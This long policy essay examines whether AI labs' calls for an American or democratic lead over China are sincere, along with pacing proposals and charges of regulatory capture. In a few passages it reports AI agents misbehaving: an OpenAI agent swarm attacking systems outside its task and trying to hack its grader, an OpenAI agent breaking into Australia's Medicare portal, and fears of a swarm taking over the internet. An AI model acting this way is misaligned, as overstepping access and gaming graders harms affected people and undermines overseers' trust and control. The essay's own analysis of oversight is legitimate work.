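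OpenAI's requests from this period provide some of the best evidence on whether the China argument drove its policies. In June 2026 the company still wanted national law to override state laws on frontier safety, but it no longer gave China as the reason and instead argued that a single framework would reduce fragmentation. This suggests that the threat from China was more a justification for the request than its cause. However, the terms OpenAI wanted had become stricter. Instead of a voluntary partnership, it now wanted Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

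In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They argued that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the co-author of its June plan, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter didn't mention keeping an American lead.

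### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

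Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI, so a pause would have produced little useful safety work. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from studying existing models.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order:

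1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
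3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking whether everyone complies.

Amodei still wanted America to lead. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". If Epoch AI is right that Chinese models trail by about seven months, American companies could slow down by a total of about seven months before losing the lead. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which would require either China's cooperation or a longer lead. Anthropic believes that tighter chip controls could provide a lead of 12 to 24 months.

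This makes the essay more consistent than it first appears. Amodei wants the lead partly so that American companies can use it to work on safety. That aim also explains why he again asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both points are fair, but neither proves that Amodei is insincere, because a person who feared Chinese AI would ask for the same chip controls as an executive who wanted weaker Chinese competitors.

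### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law based on five principles. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. His position had changed considerably since June, when his proposal concerned the release of models.

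Amodei still opposed stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He continued to support export controls while welcoming White House efforts to set up an incident hotline with China. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay had a real commercial cost, but it was short compared with the year or two he had hoped to gain.

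### How the other leaders responded

Leaders of other labs backed the September essay within hours. Berkowitz recounts that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause.

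None of these posts committed its author to much. Leicht noted three days later that the rest of the industry had not yet engaged substantively with Amodei's ideas. Companies would still have to define a slower pace and decide whether to measure it by their models' abilities or by the computing power they devote to new ones.

David Sacks made the main American argument against pacing. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they govern. In November he also called Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture, arguing that large labs could absorb its fixed costs but developers of small custom models could not.

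Sacks's dare is a good test of sincerity, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading company could favor such a plan for selfish reasons, because it would stay ahead while everyone slowed down. Anthropic passed part of the test by delaying its training run and giving evaluators access before any law required it.

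His complaint about small developers is weaker against Amodei's June proposal, which required testing only for models above a threshold of computing power and so would spare most small companies. The testing requirement could still burden a new company trying to reach the frontier, which is the kind of competitor the established labs have most reason to fear.

By then, the labs' calls had won them little in Washington. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their September warnings had met "political intransigence". In late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September that supported steps like embedded evaluators, but VandeHei and Allen noted two months later that no new law had followed.

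OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, whose authors include Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's November essay. It looked at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, and proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The paper also said that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security, so the national security argument reappeared alongside the case for limits. Hassabis, meanwhile, endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

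### Why the companies changed course

Sincere belief explains the timing of this turn fairly well. Amodei changed his policy after AI progress sped up and agents caused serious incidents. More than a thousand employees had already raised similar concerns. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Employees have less to gain than executives from rules that keep out competitors.

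The turn also counts against the idea that the labs simply follow the White House. They had other audiences besides the president. The September announcements came seven weeks before the midterm elections, when the public was worried about AI and some legislators wanted to act. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The labs may therefore have supported moderate rules to prevent harsher ones.

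Pacing also makes the companies depend on the state in a new way. Antitrust law forbids some agreements between rival companies, so competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking it, and Leicht noted that the president might use the law against them. They need officials to approve their coordination, and those officials want America to stay ahead of China. A promise to protect America's lead would help the companies get that approval, whether or not they believed in it.

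In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". This is a serious objection to the policy but weaker evidence about the motive, since people often sincerely believe things they haven't demonstrated.

Taken together, the tests suggest that belief explains much of Anthropic's concern about China, while commercial interest better explains which measures each company asks for. Companies adapt their vocabulary to their audience more than their policies. Dependence on the state explains the least, although it may explain why companies that want to slow down still promise to keep America ahead. The evidence differs greatly between companies:

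| Company | Audience | Timing | Cost | Change in 2026 | What the evidence cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wording changed more than proposals, which favours belief with some adaptation | Its case came before Trump's order, but "dominant" may echo it | Refusing customers and the Pentagon's terms favours belief over dependence | It backed pacing but kept chip controls, which fits belief or interest | Fear of China and the wish for weaker Chinese rivals |
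| OpenAI | It accepted European rules while opposing state ones, which favours interest | It used democratic lead language before Trump's order, but on the day of Biden's memorandum | A delayed listing is weak evidence of belief | It dropped the China argument but kept asking to override state laws, which favours interest | A change of mind about safety and a response to public alarm |
| Google DeepMind | Too little to compare | Democratic lead language soon after the order may be adaptation, or imitation of OpenAI | No clear loss | Hassabis backed pacing in general terms | All four explanations |
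| Meta | Too little to compare | It made the security case in 2024, so it did not copy Trump's order | No clear loss | It was not among the four labs that backed pacing on 12 September | Belief that open models help security and the wish to spread its own |
| xAI | Too little to compare | Too little to compare | Musk's endorsement cost nothing | Musk backed pacing in a short post | All four explanations |

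Anthropic could show more clearly whether belief or self-interest explains its positions if it slowed down for much longer than six weeks while its American rivals did not. OpenAI could do so by supporting strict state safety laws even if Congress never overrides them.

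## Whether an American or democratic lead can benefit everyone

Anthropic's fear of Chinese AI, if sincere, helps explain the policies the company asks for, but it doesn't show that people in Brazil, India or China would be better off if America stayed ahead. To show that, the companies need the democratic lead argument, which holds that humanity does best if democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

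### The argument at its strongest

Dario Amodei has developed the argument that a democratic lead can benefit everyone furthest. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only temporarily. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits as an incentive to cooperate. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which America shared civilian nuclear technology. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length and attacks it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

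OpenAI made its own version of the argument in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centres. It defined democratic AI by people's freedom to choose how they use it, limits on governments' use of it "to amass control", and free competition. It said the best way to advance these principles was to work closely with the US government. Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika had already written that democracies should lead, but they presented this more as a value than as a claim they argued for.

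Put together, the case has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will set the rules for everyone.
2. Democracies would set better rules and abuse their power less, because they answer to voters.
3. A wide lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe.
4. The leader can then share the benefits with the rest of the world.

### Would the leader set the rules?

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the political systems behind the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it and help determine whose interests it serves. Bauschard questions what a lead would mean, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only when it lets one side do something specific that the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack it can neither detect nor recover from.

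A country with the best models doesn't always get to make the rules. The leading labs are American, but OpenAI follows the European Union's AI Act because it wants European customers. Anthropic partly accepts this point. It treats adoption at home and sales abroad as contests separate from the one over model intelligence, and warns that China could win influence in poorer countries with cheaper, slightly weaker models.

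Amodei's answer depends on how powerful AI becomes. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, he imagined a data centre that did the work of 100 million geniuses. A country could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. A state with that workforce might impose its rules without winning customers or signing treaties.

Bauschard replies that if AI can outweigh factories, minerals, allies and everything else that makes a country strong, it is unclear why the country would still control the AI. Amodei himself warns about loss of control. The claim that the leader in AI sets the rules is therefore most convincing in futures where the leader may not control its own AI.

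### Are democracies safer leaders?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei fears that AI could remove this limit on their power by monitoring everyone, predicting dissent and controlling armed drones. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that it already uses against the Uyghurs. He writes that the most likely victims are the Chinese people, who "have no voice in the actions of their government".

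That argument concerns humanity as well as national security, because the permanent repression of 1.4 billion people would be a vast harm even if China never attacked anyone.

In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson objects that "autocratic" describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should worry about whether that state is aggressive. He lists American actions from the invasion of Vietnam to the seizure of Venezuela's president and concludes that the United States threatens other countries far more than China does.

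The distinction is sound, and it weakens the national security argument, since repression inside China doesn't by itself endanger Americans. It weakens the humanitarian argument less, because that argument also concerns Chinese victims. Robinson's comparison is one-sided too. He calls China much more trustworthy abroad without discussing its claim to Taiwan, and a country's restraint while it is weaker is little evidence of how it would behave with the best weapons. Still, given America's record, foreigners can't treat its elections as a guarantee of their safety.

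Elections make a government accountable to its own voters. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and the other 96% can't vote out a president who uses AI against them. A coalition that included India, Europe and Japan would be accountable to far more people, so accountability to voters is a better argument for a shared lead than for an American one. But the companies have mostly asked the US government for help with an American lead.

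It is also unclear how the lead would help people in China. The cameras and facial recognition in Xinjiang didn't need a frontier model, and a government two years behind the frontier would still have better tools for repression than it has today. Amodei concedes that even with a balance of power, each autocracy might use AI to repress its own population. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, is more hopeful. He thinks democracies could offer AI's benefits to autocracies that refrain from aggression, and that AI could then get round censorship and improve education until Chinese people themselves achieved democratic reform. But a government that fears democratic reform would have a reason to refuse the offer.

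### Does a wide lead leave room for caution?

Anthropic expects a close contest to make companies and governments less careful. Companies with a rival just behind them would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would put off safety rules for fear of losing. Anthropic also says Chinese labs take fewer precautions, noting that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025.

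Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he never explained how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a war, or how it would then get China to accept its safety rules. He also assumed that the US government would want to use its lead to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what people want.

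The record so far supports their doubt. American models are months ahead of Chinese ones, yet the American labs have mostly kept accelerating because their closest rivals are each other. Amodei acknowledges this in his September plan by asking for limits that all frontier companies in democracies would share. Without such limits, a lead over China doesn't stop American companies such as OpenAI and Google from racing each other.

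A leading country also can't use the same months both to make its AI safe and to stay ahead. If America is 12 months ahead and spends all 12 on safety, it reaches the dangerous stage at the same time as China, without the advantage that was supposed to let it set the rules. It could spend six months and keep six, but every month spent on safety weakens the case that its remaining lead would let it do that.

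Trying to gain a large lead may be dangerous. International relations scholars describe a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look to another like preparations for attack, so the other arms itself in response. Robinson faults Amodei for ignoring this dilemma, and finds the word "entente" an unfortunate reminder of the alliances that preceded the First World War. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were near AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

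Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would start a war over this. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and America have nuclear weapons. But America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The risk of a deliberate attack may be low, but it probably rises with the size of the lead, which this strategy tries to increase.

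Tegmark goes further and calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He was criticizing a plan that involved "scaling quickly", and Amodei has since called for slower progress at home and tighter chip controls on China. A country that extends its lead by holding back a rival doesn't have to be reckless itself, which answers part of Tegmark's objection. But chip controls are also among the measures that make Beijing suspect America of seeking dominance.

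### Would the benefits reach outsiders?

In Amodei's June plan, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking tools with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would align their rules for approving medicines, so that new drugs reached patients sooner, and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Governments less friendly to democracy could join once they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes.

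Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that the plan leaves universal membership a distant hope, although an AI-designed disease would threaten people whichever side their governments were on. That is true, but a partial coalition could still reduce the danger, and Amodei favours cooperating even with dictatorships against biological weapons. The plan is harder to reconcile with a promise to everyone, because governments decide whether to meet the conditions and their citizens suffer if they refuse, including people in dictatorships who can't vote to join.

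How much those outside the coalition would lose depends on the benefit. A company could sell a cancer drug in Shanghai even if American AI had helped discover it, so patients there could gain without access to the model. But the plan does not oblige the coalition to share. It would offer benefits partly to win support, which it would need less as it grew stronger.

### If the leading democracy changes

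Amodei compares democracies armed with powerful AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Because AI tools need so few people to operate, an elected government could turn them on its own population. He thinks the safeguards against this are already eroding in some democracies. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except "those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

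His June essay proposes barring the government from using fully autonomous weapons inside the country and from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. Courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons that received unlawful orders. Anyone facing government action would have the right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one officials were using.

Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. A wide lead would then make things worse, because no other country would be strong enough to resist. The argument for a democratic lead therefore depends on the leading country staying democratic and law-bound for as long as the lead lasts, and this condition matters more as the lead widens.

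Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence on whether American law is strong enough. A judge ruled in the company's favour against the Pentagon, but only after six months. Anthropic could at least sue in an American court, and most of the limits Amodei proposes also protect people inside the country. A foreigner abroad whom the US government monitored would have much less protection.

### Partiality and a promise to humanity

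Most people accept that a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), explained this as a division of labour in which everyone has duties to everyone, but each state looks after its own people because that usually fulfils those duties better. On this view, a state's special duty to its citizens comes from a general duty to humanity and can't simply override it. Goodin also pointed out that states may tax and conscript their citizens but not foreigners, so foreigners don't always have weaker claims.

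This can justify an American president who puts Americans first, but it is harder to apply to a company that has promised to benefit humanity. If Anthropic or OpenAI had said from the start that it worked for Americans, foreigners would have had no promise to hold it to. A trustee who looks after money for five siblings may spend more on one who is ill, but may not favour one because that sibling lives with the trustee.

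A company can still support an American lead without breaking its promise if the lead is a means of helping people in general. It would have to give losses elsewhere the same weight as American gains, and be able to explain to those who lose why the alternatives were worse for humanity. It breaks the promise if it treats an American gain as reason enough even when foreigners lose more. Some meanings of "benefit humanity" allow some people to end up worse off, but all of them require the company to consider the effects on foreigners.

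Tarun Chhabra's statement that AI companies should put American security first contradicts the promise to benefit humanity if he meant it as a final goal, but it may not if he meant that American security protects everyone. One way to tell which he meant would be to ask when the company would stop wanting America to lead. Amodei's plan requires coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, but it includes no response if the United States fails to meet that requirement.

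### Hard cases

A doctor in Chengdu with no link to the Chinese state can't use Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and it can argue that Beijing might exploit whatever access the doctor had. The doctor's loss is limited if Chinese models really are only months behind, but so is the security gained by excluding one doctor. Anthropic has a much better case against the bulk access that labs use to copy its models. If it counted the doctor's interests fully, it would at least look for a narrower rule, such as vetted access for hospitals, though China's own restrictions might prevent that. (When Anthropic cut off its other foreign users in June 2026, it was obeying an American order.)

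In practice, OpenAI seems to use "democratic" to describe where AI comes from more than how its users are governed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI for Countries, a programme for "democratic AI", had its first pilot in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the programme would help countries determine their own future. But in a document on the programme's security, OpenAI listed its guiding principles as keeping its technology lead, building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America.

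OpenAI also had a commercial reason to expand. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that partner countries would help fund the infrastructure and that growth abroad was one key to recouping OpenAI's huge investments. Emiratis may still benefit from better AI in schools and clinics, and their government might otherwise have bought Chinese systems. Amodei accepts that data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China if democratic companies control the facilities. He advises caution about very large data centres where the rule of law is weaker, because a government could seize them and use the AI for its own ends.

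Anthropic has taken Gulf money too. In July 2025, Wired's *Leaked Memo* reported that Amodei had told staff the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its funding round that September. So a Qatari state fund can own part of Anthropic, while a firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent can't buy Claude. A specific fear of China, rather than a general commitment to democracy, explains the difference, since Qatar has no lab near the frontier.

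According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is a democracy and an American ally, so the delay counts against the idea that a lead for democracies makes AI accountable to democracies in general. Australian voters had no say over OpenAI, and their government couldn't question the company about the breach until it learned of it months later. The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI favoured Americans, who might have waited just as long.

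A deliberate decision to tell the US government first is easier to defend. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on cryptography that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. It is normal to tell few people about a security flaw at first, because criminals could exploit it before anyone had fixed it. The companies also said that the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected, so organisations outside the US, such as a bank in Nigeria, know what to switch to.

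But the US government, which the companies told, includes the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned the details from Washington, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This gave the US government some control over which other countries could prepare. Telling it early fits a promise to benefit humanity if the head start was short and was meant to protect everyone's systems. It would break the promise if the companies let Washington withhold the details from other countries in order to spy on them, but there is no evidence that they did.

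Civilians killed in strikes are the hardest case for the claim that an American or democratic lead can benefit everyone. Nobody has established that Claude or another lab's model played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, but the strike still matters here because Anthropic's limits would have allowed Claude to be used in it.

A lab could argue that better targeting spares civilians, or that a particular war prevents greater harm. Either claim could be true, but a company that had promised to benefit humanity would need evidence for it, and would have to count Iranian deaths as fully as American ones. It can't make that calculation if it can't find out how the military used its model. A duty to do more for one's own citizens wouldn't change how the deaths should be counted, because it doesn't permit killing foreigners for those citizens' benefit.

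### Sharing the benefits and slowing down together

Tegmark's alternative to an American lead is to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and keep AGI off the market until developers showed they could control it. America and China would then have a reason to align their standards and press others to follow. The plan would share benefits widely without requiring much trust at the start. However, it depends on each government fearing uncontrolled AI more than falling behind.

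*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for countries that do not trust each other. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing used to train a model and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the AI applications they already had. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such controls can last, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even so, a few years of delay could be valuable if researchers used them well.

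Several groups want to start with smaller steps that would not require America to give up its lead first. Before an American–Chinese dialogue on AI planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to explore pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants them to use their talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify a later agreement.

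Rendall and colleagues also suggest that America share its safety research freely. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Likewise, no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing safety research is probably the easiest way for a company to keep its promise to people in China, since it could publish a method for making models safer without handing over the models themselves. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so companies would have to judge what to release.

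Amodei included global coordination in his September plan, although in January he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. Anthropic believes that talks with China will go best while America has a large lead, because the lead gives America more influence. Nuclear history provides some evidence against this. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up.

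Two cases aren't conclusive, and the Soviets had other reasons to refuse in 1946. But the cases suggest why China might reject a deal that froze both countries at their current levels and so made an American lead permanent. To get an agreement, Washington might have to offer China more chips under inspection or a guaranteed share in medical and scientific advances, for example. American labs would face stronger Chinese competitors, but they would also get a slowdown that several of them say they want.

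## Criticisms of the alliance between AI companies and the state

A national lead in AI can benefit everyone only if someone can make both the companies and the government use it for that purpose. Critics doubt that either side can restrain the other. Some think AI companies have too much influence over the officials who should be regulating them, while others think the government has gained too much power over the companies.

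### Capture, cooperation and state control

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should be governing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a safety charity that gets a testing rule adopted has captured the state. The term is more useful when reserved for cases in which the firms gain at the public's expense. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries with enough political power use regulation to keep out new competitors.

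*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who don't understand a technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for companies with a stake in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and a few firms hold most of the resources and know much more than their regulators.

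Companies and officials also have good reasons to cooperate. For example, the government's testing centre, CAISI, can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. State control differs from this cooperation because officials use contracts, permits or threats to decide what a company sells or says.

| Relationship | Signs an outsider could observe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperation | Officials consult rival firms and critics, publish their reasons, and sometimes decide against the firms that advised them |
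| Regulatory capture | Rules burden newcomers more than the firms that asked for them, and officials accept those firms' own tests without checking |
| State control | Firms change their products or public statements after threats, and have no practical way to appeal |

One event can show signs of both capture and state control. Before the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about a bypass to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls a system in which unchecked corporate claims decide public outcomes "the very definition of capture". But Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so it also stood to lose from the shutdown. Its motive is unclear, and the public should want companies to report dangerous flaws. Rasser's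 objection to the process is stronger, because nobody outside the government could see whether officials had checked the claim.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that the public should decide how much risk of death people accept, and that AI labs have taken over that decision.

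Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for analysing nuclear risks. Starr thought experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is and society should then decide how much danger to accept. He considered a society autocratic if it let technical experts make that decision. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers could then test a design against the limit. Starr worked on these methods during the Cold War, so Khlaaf and Myers West don't accept an arms race as an excuse for abandoning them.

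No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. According to the paper, labs and AI safety groups have filled the gap by treating rapid adoption as a measure of American strength against China. They offer general tests of a model's abilities, but a high score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model can safely help choose targets. Military engineers would instead measure how often a system fails at a particular job. Aviation regulators similarly certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft.

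Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how labs use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to produce targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target set beforehand. If a lab chooses both the target and the test, it effectively decides how many deaths are acceptable. They call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy because unreliable and easily attacked AI could weaken the American military against China, which the rush to adopt AI was supposed to prevent.

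The paper's point about testing is convincing. It cites Israel's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writing in The Cipher Brief, has a similar worry and thinks the greatest risk is the lack of a good framework for judging models before they are used in the field.

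The claim that technologists now decide how much risk to accept is less convincing. The Pentagon wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, and Anthropic wanted more reliability from autonomous weapons than the Pentagon demanded. Labs may have encouraged officials to accept more risk, but officials made the choice. The paper also dismisses many worries about AI's abilities as speculative. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since found and combined software flaws on its own, so tests for dangerous abilities address a real hazard, although they can't replace tests of a particular military system.

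### Whose democracy, and whose oversight

In *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*, Biddle (2025) criticized OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House and accused the company of never reconciling its support for American security with its promise to benefit the whole planet. The submission proposed sorting countries into three tiers. The top tier would contain countries that committed to "democratic AI principles." The middle tier would contain countries that had not done enough to enforce American export controls or protect American intellectual property. China and its close allies would be in the bottom tier, with no access to democratic AI.

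Biddle noted that OpenAI wanted its partners to follow democratic principles "set out by the US government". A country could therefore qualify by satisfying the US government, even if its own government did not answer to voters. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that working closely with the US government was critical to the company's mission because America was "uniquely positioned" to help shape global norms. Her reply explains why OpenAI might need American help but doesn't justify letting the US government define democracy for other countries.

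Biddle also quoted anonymous company insiders. One former employee called the security language "sucking up to the administration" and said that winning the race seemed to drive decisions more than humanity or national security did. Some foreign staff reportedly wondered what would happen to their own countries if America got all the superintelligent AI. These accounts are suggestive, but two unnamed sources can't establish why executives acted as they did. The Intercept, which published the article, disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. The criticism of the three tiers doesn't depend on the sources, because anyone can read the submission.

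According to the AI Now Institute, Myers West said that Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley’s big A.I. firms". But the plan included neither copyright protection nor a national override of state laws, and a government captured by the industry would probably have granted at least one of them.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and media, applies the worry about capture to the plan for slowing AI that Dario Amodei published in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. His best argument concerns the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each lab, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government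 requires them and can impose large fines.

Pay also threatens evaluators' independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs there. Evaluators who earn similar salaries from funders who have invested in Anthropic aren't independent either. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

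Karpf identifies a bad incentive but doesn't show that METR has softened a finding. Amodei's November proposals answer part of the objection, because they would make embedded evaluators compulsory. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", VandeHei and Allen reported. A mandate would provide the government force Karpf found missing, but Anthropic would still have helped design its own oversight. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

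### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also accuses a lab of seeking capture, but he concludes that the government should regulate less. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media). Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

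The charge is economically plausible, since a frightened public wants rules that large labs can afford to follow more easily than small competitors can. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls it "a convenient line" for people who want AI to move faster. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his industry profits when start-ups face few rules. But neither his interest nor Anthropic's shows that their claims are false.

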